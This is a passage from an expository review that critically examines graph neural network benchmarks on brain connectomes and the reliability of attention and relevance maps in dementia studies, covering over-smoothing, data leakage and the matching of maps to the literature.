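Han and colleagues tested the models on four functional MRI cohorts, none of them a dementia cohort. ABIDE pools scans from 17 sites, and the task was to separate 516 people with autism from 493 without. In the Philadelphia cohort (PNC, 504 young people), the models predicted sex. In the other two, they predicted a score for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. These were the Human Connectome Project (HCP), with 982 healthy adults, and the ABCD study, with 7,327 American children aged nine or ten.

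Han and colleagues compared eight graph models, including the GCN, the GAT, BrainGNN and the Brain Network Transformer, with three neural networks without message passing and a set of classical methods. The classical methods included logistic regression and kernel ridge regression, which predicts a person's score from the scores of people with similar connectomes. The main settings were tuned for the simple models as well as the complex ones. On the two classification tasks, logistic regression and plain multilayer perceptrons (ordinary neural networks, or MLPs) beat most of the graph models and did not differ significantly from the best of them. Kernel ridge regression and a penalized linear regression did the same on the two intelligence tasks.

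Earlier papers often left out such baselines, and those that included them disagreed. According to Han and colleagues, the BrainGNN study found that support vector machines and random forests sometimes beat graph models while MLPs did badly, whereas the NeuroGraph study found strong MLPs and weak random forests. Results for the same model also vary between papers. Kan and colleagues reported an AUC of 80.2 per cent for their Brain Network Transformer on the autism dataset ABIDE, but in the newer benchmark, which included that transformer, no existing model exceeded 73.7 per cent on ABIDE.

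In the more informative experiment, Han and colleagues kept only the strongest K per cent of connections and lowered K to zero, where the network processes each region's features separately, with no messages between regions. The GCN, the GAT and two other general-purpose graph networks predicted worse as K increased, and BrainGNN did best at low K.

With K at zero, each region still has its connection profile as its features, so every correlation remains in the input and the result does not mean that connectivity is useless. The sweep shows that mixing the profiles of different regions, which already record how the regions relate, lowers accuracy.

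The Brain Network Transformer and NeuroGraph kept their accuracy at every density. Both have residual connections, which in NeuroGraph attach the flattened connectome to the output of the graph layers. When Han and colleagues removed these connections, accuracy fell with density as it had for the other models. With the connections in place, the transformer predicted about as well even when its regions could not attend to one another, which undermines reading its attention weights as the reason for its predictions. Lara Rangel and Heinbaugh, in *On the Limits of Applying Graph Transformers for Brain Connectome Classification*, report the same pattern on the NeuroGraph benchmark datasets, where graph networks and graph transformers kept their accuracy after every edge was removed.

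### Why message passing can hurt

The proposed cause is over-smoothing, the tendency of repeated averaging to make all regions look alike. Split a region's feature list into a part s that it shares with its neighbours and a part u_i of its own. Averaging over m regions, itself included, gives

s + (1/m) Σ_j u_j

Averaging a region's signal with its neighbours' leaves the part they share unchanged. If the individual parts are unrelated and equally variable, averaging m regions reduces the standard deviation of the individual part to 1/√m of its original value. A region with ten neighbours has m = 11, so its individual part shrinks to about 30 per cent in one layer. In the three-region example from the previous section, a GCN on fully linked regions gives all three the same value, 0.87. Swapping the hippocampus's message with the visual region's would not change that value, so the network could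 no longer distinguish which of them was abnormal. Attention reduces this effect but does not remove it, because softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so each head still computes a weighted average.

To check for over-smoothing, Han and colleagues took the region features from the last layer of a GCN, a GAT and the transformer without its bypass, and calculated the mean cosine similarity between regions. A value of 1 means that two feature lists point in the same direction. Denser graphs generally gave higher similarity, and higher similarity correlated significantly with worse predictions in all four cohorts. However, each data point was a different graph density, so density could have affected similarity and prediction for separate reasons. The bypass experiment makes over-smoothing the more likely explanation, because a bypass preserves the individual signal that averaging dilutes.

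Connectomes are unusually prone to this because their rows are redundant. Effective rank measures this redundancy. A common definition divides each singular value of the feature table by the sum of all of them to get shares p_k, then computes exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k). Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, since nearly all the variation lies along one direction. Han and colleagues found effective ranks ranging from 7 per cent of the number of features in the Philadelphia data to 38 per cent in the HCP data (about 50 of 132). ABCD, with by far the most participants, had an effective rank of 34 for 360 features, or 9 per cent. When rows overlap this much, the shared part s is already large before the first layer is applied.

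### One model, two maps

Han and colleagues then built a model that avoids the problem. Its final layer combines two pathways. One is linear and takes the flattened connectome. The other is a GAT whose region features come from the fMRI time series, compressed by a small convolutional network, so that neighbouring regions have different information to exchange. The linear pathway dominated prediction so strongly that the GAT tended to stay undertrained, so they froze the linear pathway and trained the GAT alone for the first 10 to 50 passes through the data.

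| Cohort | Measure | Best existing model | Two-pathway model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE (autism) | AUC | 0.737 | 0.732 |
| PNC (sex) | AUC | 0.827 | 0.834 |
| HCP (intelligence) | correlation with true score | 0.270 | 0.247 |
| ABCD (intelligence) | correlation with true score | 0.348 | 0.358 |

The differences are all smaller than the standard deviation across the ten runs. They also do not show how much attention adds, which would require comparing the full model with its linear half.

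The model's two halves, the GAT and the linear model, gave different maps. On the ABCD children, the GAT's attention weights concentrated on connections within functional systems, especially the default mode, somatomotor and central executive networks, and on connections between matching regions in the left and right hemispheres. The top 20 regions were mostly in the frontal lobe and the medial temporal cortex. The linear weights were spread more evenly across the brain. The strongest positive ones were in the salience and somatomotor networks, and the strongest negative ones were in the default mode network, including the posterior cingulate. Han and colleagues call the maps complementary, with the GAT capturing local structure and the linear model capturing global structure.

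That reading is possible, but the attention map may have little to do with fluid intelligence. The GAT could attend only to positively correlated regions, and regions in the same system, or in matching places in the two hemispheres, are strongly correlated in nearly everyone. Attention averaged over all test participants would probably highlight these regions whatever the model was predicting. The linear weights at least come from the half of the model that did most of the predicting. Neither map explains much, though, because a correlation of 0.358 between predicted and true scores corresponds to about 13 per cent of the variation in fluid intelligence. A dementia researcher could report different regions from the same model and the same people, depending on which map they published.

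### Other features, other graphs, other scans

Han and colleagues are careful not to overgeneralize their result. They tested only two kinds of region feature (connection profiles and time-series embeddings), built every graph from Pearson correlations, and used no structural connectivity. A defender of graph networks could fairly argue that a better choice on any of these would change the outcome.

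Some evidence suggests that the obvious improvements to graph construction do little. Ge and colleagues gave three graph networks additional features for each connection. Averaged over networks and atlases, accuracy went from 62.5 to 62.1 per cent on autism data and from 76.3 to 76.1 per cent on resting scans of healthy adults. A finer atlas helped more. On the resting scans, average accuracy without the extra features rose from 73.2 per cent with 100 regions to 80.4 per cent with 1,000. A linear model might also gain from a finer atlas, so graph networks benefit in the comparison only if they gain more.

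*LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2025) tested a GCN on 84-region structural connectomes from ADNI, for 152 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 152 cognitively normal people matched for age and sex. Each region's features only identified which region it was, and the strengths of the white-matter connections entered along the edges. This network should suffer less from redundant inputs than one that uses connection profiles as features. In repeated cross-validation it reached 68.9 per cent accuracy, against 69.9 for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), 66.4 for a support vector machine and 58.6 for a single decision tree.

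The graph network tied with a random forest, and neither did well on a balanced task where guessing scores 50 per cent. Andrews and colleagues also trained a random forest on only the six connections that a first forest had ranked highest, and it scored 70.7 per cent. If that figure holds, six connections predict almost as well as the GCN did with the whole white-matter network. But the figure is reliable only if the researchers chose the six without using the test participants. Their description leaves this unclear, because it says the forest's importance scores refer to the full dataset.

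### Functional scans of dementia patients

*Machine Learning on Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (Ding, Dan and colleagues, 2024) is close to a dementia version of Han's comparison. It benchmarks 13 neural networks on six public datasets, two of which concern Alzheimer's. Its only simple baseline is an MLP, and it has no logistic regression or density sweep. On 250 ADNI scans, the MLP ranked first of the 13 with 80.4 per cent accuracy, and the GCN ranked second from last with 74.4 per cent. The gap is 15 scans, and the standard deviation across folds was about four points for each model, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

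The OASIS results look better but are less informative. All 13 models scored between 87.1 and 88.6 per cent on 1,247 scans. Two of them, both recurrent networks, had an accuracy of 87.07 per cent, a precision of 75.82 and an F1 score (which combines precision with the share of cases found) of 81.05. A program that always chose the larger group would get the same scores. If that group makes up a share p of the data, the program's accuracy is p, its class-weighted precision is p² and its class-weighted F1 is 2p²/(1 + p). With p = 0.8707, these come to 87.1, 75.8 and 81.1 per cent. The GCN, at 88.1 per cent, therefore classified only about 13 more scans correctly than this program would, and an attention map from any of the 13 models would explain predictions that are at best slightly more accurate than the program's.

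Some results from the same benchmark favour message passing. On Parkinson's data, with four groups and only 209 scans, the GCN reached 68.0 per cent and the MLP 59.0. On autism data the figures were 62.9 and 58.8. *Brain functional connectivity analysis of fMRI-based Alzheimer's disease data* (Alarjani and Almarri, 2025) also describes a GCN for detecting MCI on OASIS-3 that averaged 80.3 per cent, 23.5 per cent above a support vector machine and 11.7 above an ordinary GCN. If those gaps are percentage points, the support vector machine got 56.8 per cent. A result that low may reflect poor tuning more than any advantage of using graphs.

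| Data | People or scans | Graph model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, structural connectomes (Andrews and colleagues) | 304 people | GCN 68.9% | Random forest 69.9% |
| ADNI, functional MRI (Ding and colleagues) | 250 scans | GCN 74.4% | MLP 80.4% |
| OASIS, functional MRI (Ding and colleagues) | 1,247 scans | GCN 88.1% | MLP 87.3%; always the larger group 87.1% |

None of these rows shows a clear gain or a clear harm from message passing on Alzheimer's data. Han's sweep did find clear harm on the other cohorts, but the size of that effect can't be assumed to hold for patients in their seventies without running the sweep on them.

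### A graph model against an ordinary MRI scan

Even if graph networks predict better than other models on connectomes, a clinic would want to know whether connectomes predict better than a routine scan. *Biomarker Investigation Using Multiple Brain Measures from MRI Through Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Coluzzi, Bordin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 692 OASIS-3 sessions from 543 people. It classed 557 sessions as healthy (a Clinical Dementia Rating of 0) and 135 as Alzheimer's disease (any higher rating). Of those 135, 97 had a rating of 0.5, so most of the "disease" class had very mild impairment.

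The graph model, BC-GCN-SE, took structural connectomes of 132 regions as input, without region features. Its layers combine connections along paths through the brain network, and extra blocks strengthen or weaken whole feature maps. The comparison model was ResNet18, an image network pretrained on more than a million photographs and adapted to three-dimensional T1-weighted scans, the standard anatomical MRI. Both were tested with ten-fold cross-validation, with all of a person's sessions in the same fold.

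| | BC-GCN-SE (connectome) | ResNet18 (ordinary MRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients correctly identified (median) | 0.703 | 0.817 |
| Healthy people correctly identified (median) | 0.738 | 0.816 |
| Accuracy (median) | 0.742 | 0.811 |

Always answering "healthy" would be right for 80.5 per cent of the sessions, so neither model looks good on accuracy, and the first two rows of the table matter more. If its rates held across all 692 sessions, the graph model would flag about 95 of the 135 patient sessions and 146 healthy ones, so six in ten alarms would be false. The image network would flag about 110 patient sessions and 102 healthy ones.

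The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of message passing, since the two models differ in data, architecture and pretraining. Coluzzi and colleagues suggest that pretraining probably helped ResNet18 and that noise in fibre tracking may have held back the connectome model. A logistic regression on the same connectomes would have shown how much of the gap came from the data, but the study compared only these two networks.

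Its main interest was in the maps. For each session, Coluzzi and colleagues computed Grad-CAM heatmaps at several depths of the network and averaged them into one table G, with a value for each pair of regions. A region's relevance is its mean over all its connections:

RV_p = (1/131) Σ_{q≠p} G_pq

For the image network, a region's relevance is the average heatmap value over its voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), which puts both models on the same 132-region atlas. The researchers discarded misclassified sessions, averaged each person's repeat sessions, and tested whether each region's relevance differed between patients and healthy people, correcting for multiple tests. They also ranked the regions and looked at the top 20.

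Relevance differed significantly in 70 regions for the image network and 46 for the graph model, with 22 in common. The researchers had named eight medial temporal regions in advance as targets for the image network, and seven of them differed significantly, including the hippocampus on both sides. The target for the graph model was the default mode network, where 16 of 31 regions differed significantly, compared with 30 of the 101 regions outside it. But the graph model showed no significant difference in the hippocampus, the precuneus or the posterior cingulate, which are among the best-established sites of early Alzheimer's damage. Several cerebellar regions ranked near the top instead. Coluzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be picking up spurious features, and also cite studies that report cerebellar changes in Alzheimer's.

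The maps come from different models than the ones whose accuracy appears in the table. After cross-validation, the researchers trained one final version of each network on a new split, with 90 per cent of the data for training and 10 per cent for deciding when to stop. They then applied it to the entire dataset to produce the classifications and the maps, so the network had trained on about nine in ten of the mapped sessions. A network can fit quirks of its training scans that do not generalise to other people, and its gradients will reflect those quirks. Training also pushes the outputs for the two groups apart, so we should expect some difference in relevance between the groups even where the network has fitted noise. Computing each person's map with the cross-validation model from which that person was held out would have avoided the problem with little extra work.

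Coluzzi and colleagues also report that 135 of the anatomical scans came from one type of scanner and 557 from another, the same numbers as the patient and healthy sessions. This could be a coincidence or an error in the paper. If scanner type did match diagnosis, a network could score well by recognising the scanner, though its score would then probably be higher than 82 per cent. A count of scans by scanner type and diagnosis would show whether they match.

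### Published accuracies for diagnosis and progression

Most dementia papers report higher figures than these. In the tables Ali and colleagues compiled, graph networks using only structural MRI from ADNI separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 85.8 to 92.6 per cent accuracy. Those using only functional MRI from ADNI were 79.1 to 90.4 per cent accurate. So the functional connectome, the basis of most attention maps, has no visible advantage over an anatomical scan, even for distinguishing people whose symptoms already differ.

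High accuracy on one cohort also does not reliably carry over to another. One network in the tables scored 89.0 per cent on ADNI and 67.2 per cent on 193 people from OASIS. Even within OASIS, two studies that both applied graph networks to functional MRI reached 99.2 and 77.5 per cent. The most obvious possible causes of this 22-point difference are the choice of participants and the way of splitting the data.

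For progression from MCI to dementia, accuracies in the review range from about 71 to 92 per cent. The lowest, 71.1 per cent, came from 133 stable and 75 progressive participants, where always answering "stable" would score 63.9. The highest, 92.3 per cent, came from a model that received cognitive scores, spinal-fluid measurements and risk factors as well as scans, so it is hard to attribute its accuracy to the brain images. One study in the tables added inputs one at a time to the population graph of 618 people, which reached 73.2 per cent on structural MRI. Adding PET scans raised this to 77.4. Including participants' sex raised it further to 79.2, as did including a standard cognitive screening test instead. Including a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's gave 80.0. The difference between 77.4 and 79.2 is about five of the 289 people with MCI.

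None of the studies in the review that used functional MRI alone report a result for stable against progressive MCI. Those that compare different MCI groups compare early with late MCI. The review therefore offers the least support for functional attention maps on the prediction clinicians most want, which is whether MCI will progress.

### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage means that information about the test participants reaches the model before the test. It can make a useless model look accurate, and the easiest way to cause it is to split the data by scan instead of by person. Suppose everyone in a study has two scans and the researcher randomly divides the scans into five parts. For any test scan, there is about an 80 per cent chance that the same person's other scan is in the training data. A network that has learned nothing about dementia but can recognise individual brains could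 copy the label in those cases and guess in the rest, which gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 per cent accuracy. Its importance map would show the regions that make people's brains recognisable. This can happen with real data because diagnoses rarely change. In the OASIS-3 study by Coluzzi and colleagues, only 12 of the 543 people had sessions in both classes, so it was essential to group the folds by person.

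Choosing features before splitting the data is harder to spot. If 100 people with 4,005 connections each are randomly labelled, 50 as patients and 50 as healthy, some connections will differ between the groups by chance, and the ten that differ most will each show a gap of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation. If a researcher picks those ten using everyone's data before cross-validation, the gaps will also appear in the test folds, because the test participants helped to create them. If the ten gaps are independent, a simple classifier can reach about 85 per cent accuracy, although its true accuracy is 50 per cent. The chosen connections would also produce a neat brain map, even though the differences arose by chance. Repeating the selection inside each training fold, as Zhao and colleagues did for their edge-based transformer, avoids this problem.

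Audits have found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. In connectome-based models, selecting features on the full data and repeating subjects drastically inflate performance, while other forms of leakage have minor effects. Small samples make the inflation worse, and they are common in Alzheimer's research. For example, Ali and colleagues list a diffusion-MRI study that reported 89 per cent accuracy with 48 participants, twelve in each of four groups.

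Milder forms of data leakage occur even in careful work. Coluzzi and colleagues used the held-out fold in their cross-validation both to choose which version of the network to keep and to calculate the reported score, which favours versions that happened to suit that fold. Han avoided this by choosing the version on people outside the test set. Readers usually cannot tell from an accuracy figure which procedure was used. Mhanna, Achard and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive benchmark of graph neural networks, graph kernels*, compared graph and classical methods on resting-state connectomes. They published the code, the random seeds, the membership of every fold and the full log of predictions, so anyone can check whether a person appears in both the training and test sets.

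## The regions dementia studies highlight, and the practice of matching them to the literature

Dementia researchers who publish an importance map usually rank the regions, name the top few, and cite earlier studies that link each one to Alzheimer's disease. In their survey of explainable graph networks for dementia, Tewari and colleagues credit such networks with enabling "the identification of disease-relevant biomarkers". This is a claim about the disease, but a ranking of regions describes, at best, one trained model, so the evidence linking those regions to the disease has to come from the cited studies.

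### What the papers claim

The most complete map comes from *HOI-Brain* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a separate model from the edge-centric transformer of 2026. Besides ordinary correlations, it uses information on how groups of four regions fluctuate together. It classified ADNI participants as healthy, MCI or Alzheimer's with 75.9 per cent accuracy (standard deviation 8.6 points), against 70.7 for logistic regression and 60.0 for a GAT. The researchers combined the attention tables of the model's first layer, averaged them over everyone in the dataset, both patients and healthy people, and gave each of the atlas's 90 regions one score. The ten highest-scoring regions were the caudate nucleus, parahippocampal gyrus and olfactory cortex on both sides, the left hippocampus, the left amygdala, part of the right temporal pole, and the right Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory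 cortex.

Zhao and colleagues make all three kinds of claim about these regions. Their statement that "Higher attention scores indicate greater discriminative power of the regions" is about the model. They also compare how selected sets of four regions fluctuate together in each diagnostic group, which is evidence about patients. Finally, they make claims about the disease, concluding that the regions "may have sustained varying degrees of damage" and that one set of four may be disrupted throughout the illness, "playing a critical role in AD pathogenesis".

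The patient comparison is the most useful part, but its evidence is much weaker than that wording suggests. Ten regions can form 210 sets of four, and six of these appear in the results. The correction for multiple testing covers the three pairwise comparisons within each set, but not the choice among 210 sets. One set (right caudate, left hippocampus, right parahippocampal gyrus, left amygdala) is presented as a potential biomarker for early diagnosis, yet the test across all three diagnostic groups gave p = 0.0875. The set with the "critical role" did better, with an effect size for MCI against healthy people equivalent to an AUC of about 0.67. That is a real difference if it holds up, but it is far too small to diagnose anyone.

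Two papers from one Istanbul group show how much maps can differ even when the patients are probably the same. In the 2024 conference paper *Disentangled Attention Graph Neural Network for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, Gamgam, Kabakcioglu and colleagues trained a GAT on the structural connectomes of 36 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 70 with MCI. The attention heads of an ordinary GAT had come out almost identical, so they added a penalty that pushes the heads apart. It measures the distance between two heads as the sum of the absolute differences in a region's attention weights, averaged over regions. Because each head's weights for a region sum to 1, this distance cannot exceed 2, which the researchers set as the target. The penalty therefore pushes two heads apart until they give weight to no neighbour in common. With the penalty, the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.87.

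Gamgam and colleagues then averaged each head's attention over all patients and picked the regions more than three standard deviations above the mean. For one head, these were the left orbital gyri and the left temporal pole. For another, they were the superior frontal gyri on both sides. Three of these four regions belong to the default mode network. The heads highlight different regions partly because of the penalty, and the network without the penalty predicted nearly as well, with heads that all looked alike.

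Bayır, Yüksel Dal and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Latent Space Manifold of Brain Connectomes*, studied 18 people with Alzheimer's dementia, 46 with MCI and 24 with subjective cognitive impairment, meaning memory complaints without a measurable deficit. The Alzheimer's and MCI counts match those of the private dataset in the 2024 paper. Their network contains a GAT layer and an attention readout, but the published brain maps use neither. The network placed each person on a two-dimensional chart. The researchers selected the people typical of each group on that chart, built a reference from the connectomes of the subjective-impairment group, and scored each region by how far the patients' raw connection strengths differed from that reference.

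This comparison of patients does not use attention. It highlighted the precuneus and superior parietal lobule on both sides, the right angular gyrus and the right postcentral gyrus. None of these is among the four regions from the 2024 paper, but the two studies compared different groups, and the earlier map also included 42 ADNI patients, so the lists need not match. Both papers still link their regions to the default mode network. Bayır and colleagues also mapped MCI against subjective impairment, although their network separated those two groups with an AUC of only 0.55. A deviation map can be computed for any two groups, including two random halves of one group.

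Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-SeeGraph*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, and treated each electrode as a node. Their model learns a mask over pairs of electrodes, much as GNNExplainer does, but learns it during training and applies it before a GAT processes the graph. The researchers plotted the mask for 30 people with Alzheimer's and 20 healthy people from a hospital in Shenzhen. The patients' strongest links clustered around the temporal electrodes on one side of the head, while healthy people's strongest links more often crossed between the hemispheres.

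A mask of this kind is better evidence about the model than attention weights are, because it acts directly on the connections. But the model also receives each electrode's frequency spectrum, which the mask does not cover. Accuracy in Shenzhen fell from 87.4 to 85.5 per cent when Wu and colleagues removed the connectivity stream, and to 75.8 per cent when they removed the frequency features instead. These figures are rough, since a fifth of the Shenzhen participants is ten people, but they suggest that the connections on the map contributed little to the model's accuracy.

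The maps from Khalvandi and colleagues do not show any brain regions, because the nodes in their graphs are people. The paper includes the gates for ten training episodes and three drawings of attention between participants. Some neighbours get more weight than others in the drawings, which is expected because softmax weights are almost never exactly equal. A simple test of whether these weights are meaningful would compare the patient's later clinical course with those of high-weight and low-weight neighbours.

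In each of these four papers, the conclusion reaches past what the researchers scored:

| Study | Wording of the claim | Claim is about | Evidence is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamgam and colleagues | regions "neurologically relevant to ADD" (Alzheimer's dementia) | disease | model |
| Bayır and colleagues | precuneus has "potential utility as a sensitive biomarker" | disease | patients |
| Wu and colleagues | connectivity that is "disease-relevant" and "consistent with clinical evidence" | disease | model |
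| Khalvandi and colleagues | "clinically meaningful subject relationships" | patients | model |

### What a check against anatomy can catch

Comparing a map with the literature is useful because Alzheimer's disease has well-established early sites of damage. If an accurate classifier produced a map with nothing in the medial temporal lobe, the posterior cingulate, the precuneus or the temporoparietal cortex, the absence would need explaining. The researchers might have scrambled the numbering of the atlas or swapped the hemispheres, or the network might have learned to detect head motion. The comparison takes little effort and can catch such errors before anyone runs a more demanding test. An odd pattern of regions made Coluzzi and colleagues suspect their own graph model.

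Comparing a map with the literature tests the map only if researchers let a mismatch count against it. HOI-Brain's Parkinson's results are an example of a mismatch that did not count. Parkinson's disease kills the cells that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia, a set of deep structures that includes the caudate, putamen and pallidum. The atlas has six such regions, three on each side, and they rank 33rd, 54th, 56th, 64th, 75th and 82nd out of 90 in the Parkinson's map. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that the disease disturbs the circuit running through the basal ganglia, and match that evidence to the thalamus, which ranks eighth.

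The first-ranked region in that map is PCG.R, the atlas's abbreviation for the right posterior cingulate gyrus. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a sensorimotor node and connect it to the movement problems of Parkinson's. They apparently read it as the precentral gyrus, the motor cortex, which the same table lists separately as PreCG and ranks 73rd on the right and 85th on the left. So they found supporting literature for a region that their map did not highlight.

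The low ranks may have an innocent explanation. The model compared Parkinson's patients with people in the stage before diagnosis, whose basal ganglia may already be damaged. Its accuracy was only 66.1 per cent, against 64.2 per cent for a support vector machine. But a reader who sees only the top ten regions and their citations cannot tell that the low ranks need explaining.

### How often a random list would match

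Suppose an atlas has N regions, earlier papers have implicated K of them in the disease, and a map highlights n. If the map were random, the probability of exactly k matches would be

P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Alzheimer's imaging is an old and busy field, so K is large. If papers have implicated 45 of 90 regions, a random top ten contains five matches on average, and at least three in about 96 per cent of cases. Even seven or more would turn up 16 per cent of the time. Shorter reference lists make the same number of matches far more informative:

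| Regions on the reference list (of 90) | Average matches in a random top ten | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5.0 | 96% | 63% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 71% | 20% |
| 15 | 1.7 | 22% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 8% | 0.1% |

A match is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that faithful maps produce it more often than unfaithful ones. With 45 regions on the list, even if every faithful map had at least three matches, seeing three or more would favour faithfulness by a factor of only 1/0.955, or 1.05. With 15 on the list, five or more matches happen by chance 1% of the time. If half of all faithful maps had at least five, seeing five or more would favour faithfulness by a factor of about 50. The length of the list matters more than the content of the citations, and papers almost never fix a list in advance.

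A strict list of regions linked to Alzheimer's contains the hippocampus, parahippocampal gyrus, amygdala, posterior cingulate and precuneus on both sides, ten regions in all. Four of them are in the top ten of HOI-Brain's Alzheimer's map, which counts in the map's favour because a random map would do as well only 1.2 per cent of the time. The temporoparietal cortex is also an established site, and adding its angular, supramarginal, inferior parietal and middle temporal regions on both sides brings the list to 18. The map still has four matches, but the chance of a random map doing as well rises to 11 per cent. Both lists are defensible, so someone who has already seen the map could pick the one that gives the better result.

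The formula also treats the ten regions as independent draws, but neighbouring regions such as the hippocampus, amygdala and parahippocampal gyrus have similar signals, so a network that favours one will tend to favour the others. Four matches in one part of the brain are therefore closer to one or two independent matches. The emphasis on these regions does seem specific to ADNI, since the left hippocampus ranks 35th in the autism map and 84th in the Parkinson's map. A ranking can't show whether the emphasis reflects Alzheimer's disease, old age or ADNI's scanners.

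Zhao and colleagues also cite literature for the remaining regions. They explain the olfactory cortex by the loss of smell in Alzheimer's, and Heschl's gyrus partly by hearing loss, a known risk factor for dementia. They say that the sensory regions need validation in independent cohorts. The caudate appears on both sides in the top ten for Alzheimer's and again in the top ten for autism. They match it to reports of altered caudate connectivity when discussing Alzheimer's, and to a link with repetitive behaviour when discussing autism. If every region in the top ten can be matched to a citation, the set of regions that count as a match in effect includes most of the brain.

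### The misses

The number of highlighted regions that match the literature means little without the number of expected regions that the map missed, which published maps rarely include. The misses can be counted for HOI-Brain only because its appendix ranks all 90 regions. In its Alzheimer's map, the right precuneus ranks 63rd, with a lower score than it would get if attention were split evenly, and the angular gyri rank 56th and 66th. The left posterior cingulate ranks 12th, just outside the list of highlighted regions.

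Some methods cannot highlight certain regions, whatever the network learns. Both Istanbul papers used the Destrieux atlas, which divides the surface of the cortex into 148 parcels and leaves out the hippocampus, so neither map could have highlighted the best-known site of early Alzheimer's damage. EEG is also limited, because scalp electrodes pick up little from deep structures. Each electrode also records a mixture of signals from a wide area, so "temporal" in Wu and colleagues' map refers to where the electrodes sit.

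When researchers do report a region that doesn't match the literature, they can usually explain it. Bayır and colleagues found changes in sensory, visual and frontal regions that should be spared until late in the disease according to Braak staging, the standard six-stage account of how tau tangles spread from the medial temporal lobe to the rest of the cortex. They suggest that these regions may be affected much earlier than the staging predicts, and that their connections first strengthen to compensate for damage elsewhere and later fail. This could be true, but if regions that fit the staging confirm the model's map and regions that don't are explained by compensation, no region could count against the map. Repeated scans of the same people over several years could test the compensation idea, but Bayır and colleagues list the lack of such data as a limitation.

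The expected answer seems to have shaped how Wu and colleagues read their results. They trained their model on one EEG frequency band at a time and report that the alpha, beta and delta bands carried the strongest diagnostic signal, in line with clinical evidence that dementia weakens alpha and beta waves and strengthens slow delta waves. The alpha and beta results do fit that evidence, but in their own table for the Shenzhen data, delta had the lowest accuracy of the five bands (69.3 per cent) and the lowest AUC (0.795). It was also last on both measures when the researchers added noise to the recordings. The other cohort has no delta data.

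Studies would do better to list the expected regions before training and then publish the rank of every listed region, including those that rank low. Coluzzi and colleagues came close to this by naming their target regions in advance.

### Attention that is almost equal everywhere

Rankings also don't show how large the differences between regions are. In HOI-Brain, the scores in each table add up to 1 within rounding, so each score is a region's share of all the attention in the model's first layer. Equal attention would give each of the 90 regions a score of 0.0111. The autism scores range from 0.0102 to 0.0133 (the right inferior temporal gyrus), the Parkinson's scores from 0.0100 to 0.0130 and the Alzheimer's scores from 0.0090 to 0.0153. The ten highest-scoring regions together receive 12.0 per cent of the attention in the autism map, 12.2 in the Parkinson's map and 13.7 in the Alzheimer's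 map, compared with 11.1 per cent if the shares were equal.

The entropy formula that gives a connectome's effective rank can also measure how many regions the attention is effectively spread over. Perfectly even attention would give 90, and the Alzheimer's map gives about 89. The difference in attention at the top-ten cut-off is also tiny. Heschl's gyrus made the top ten with 0.0131, and the next region, part of the right orbitofrontal cortex, missed it with 0.0130. Retraining the network from another random seed could easily swap them, and the discussion would then be about the orbitofrontal cortex instead of hearing.

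Few readers would notice any of this from a brain picture, because software usually stretches the scores to fill the colour scale. The common method is min–max rescaling:

s′ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

The highest region becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, whatever the distance between them. Applied to some of the Alzheimer's scores, it gives this:

| Region | Score | Multiple of an equal share | After rescaling |
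|---|---|---|---|
| Right caudate (1st) | 0.0153 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Left hippocampus (2nd) | 0.0147 | 1.32 | 0.90 |
| Left precuneus (22nd) | 0.0122 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Right hippocampus (28th) | 0.0115 | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| Right precuneus (63rd) | 0.0103 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Right middle frontal gyrus (90th) | 0.0090 | 0.81 | 0.00 |

In the rescaled column, the left hippocampus looks more than twice as important as the right one, but its original score is only 28 per cent higher. A network that gave one region 90 per cent of its attention and another almost none would produce a map with the same range of colours. Drawing only the top ten regions has a similar effect, because readers can't compare them with the rest. Scores from Grad-CAM and similar methods, including the regional relevance that Coluzzi and colleagues computed, have no natural unit such as a share of 1/90, which makes their rescaled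 maps even harder to interpret. For transformers, colouring attention maps by multiples of an equal share, with 1 in the middle of the scale, would solve the problem.

For a GAT on a thresholded or structural graph, the baseline is less simple because regions differ in their number of neighbours. Gamgam and colleagues describe their region score as the row sum of the averaged attention table, and Zhao and colleagues describe theirs as a row mean. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so either score would be the same for every region. Both groups must in practice have added up the attention each region receives from the others. On a structural graph, that total depends heavily on the number of neighbours. A region linked to 60 others receives 60 shares of attention and will outscore a region with ten links even if the network spreads its attention evenly.

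This could explain part of the 2024 result. The superior frontal gyrus is one of the largest parcels in the Destrieux atlas, and a large parcel catches more of the traced fibres, so it tends to have more neighbours. It would then stand out in a map of received attention whether the map came from healthy people, patients, or a network with random weights. Gamgam and colleagues could check this by subtracting the score each region would receive under equal attention from its observed score.

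### One map for everyone

Nearly equal scores have two possible causes. One is that every region spreads its attention evenly. The attention step then gives each region almost the same message, the average of the whole brain, and any information that distinguishes patients must reach the classifier another way. The other is that attention is concentrated on different regions in different people, and averaging across people has hidden the peaks. For example, if each of 90 people has half of the attention in their map on a different region and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 89, every individual map has a sharp peak, but the group average is exactly 1/90 everywhere.

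Published average maps don't show whether a network relied on the same regions in every patient. This matters for dementia because many people with an Alzheimer's diagnosis also have vascular or other disease. A network might reasonably rely on different regions in different patients, and the average might not describe any of them. Averaging patients with healthy people, as Zhao and colleagues did, blurs the map further. Rescaling each person's map to the range 0 to 1 before averaging adds to the problem, because a person with almost flat attention then counts as much as one with a strong peak.

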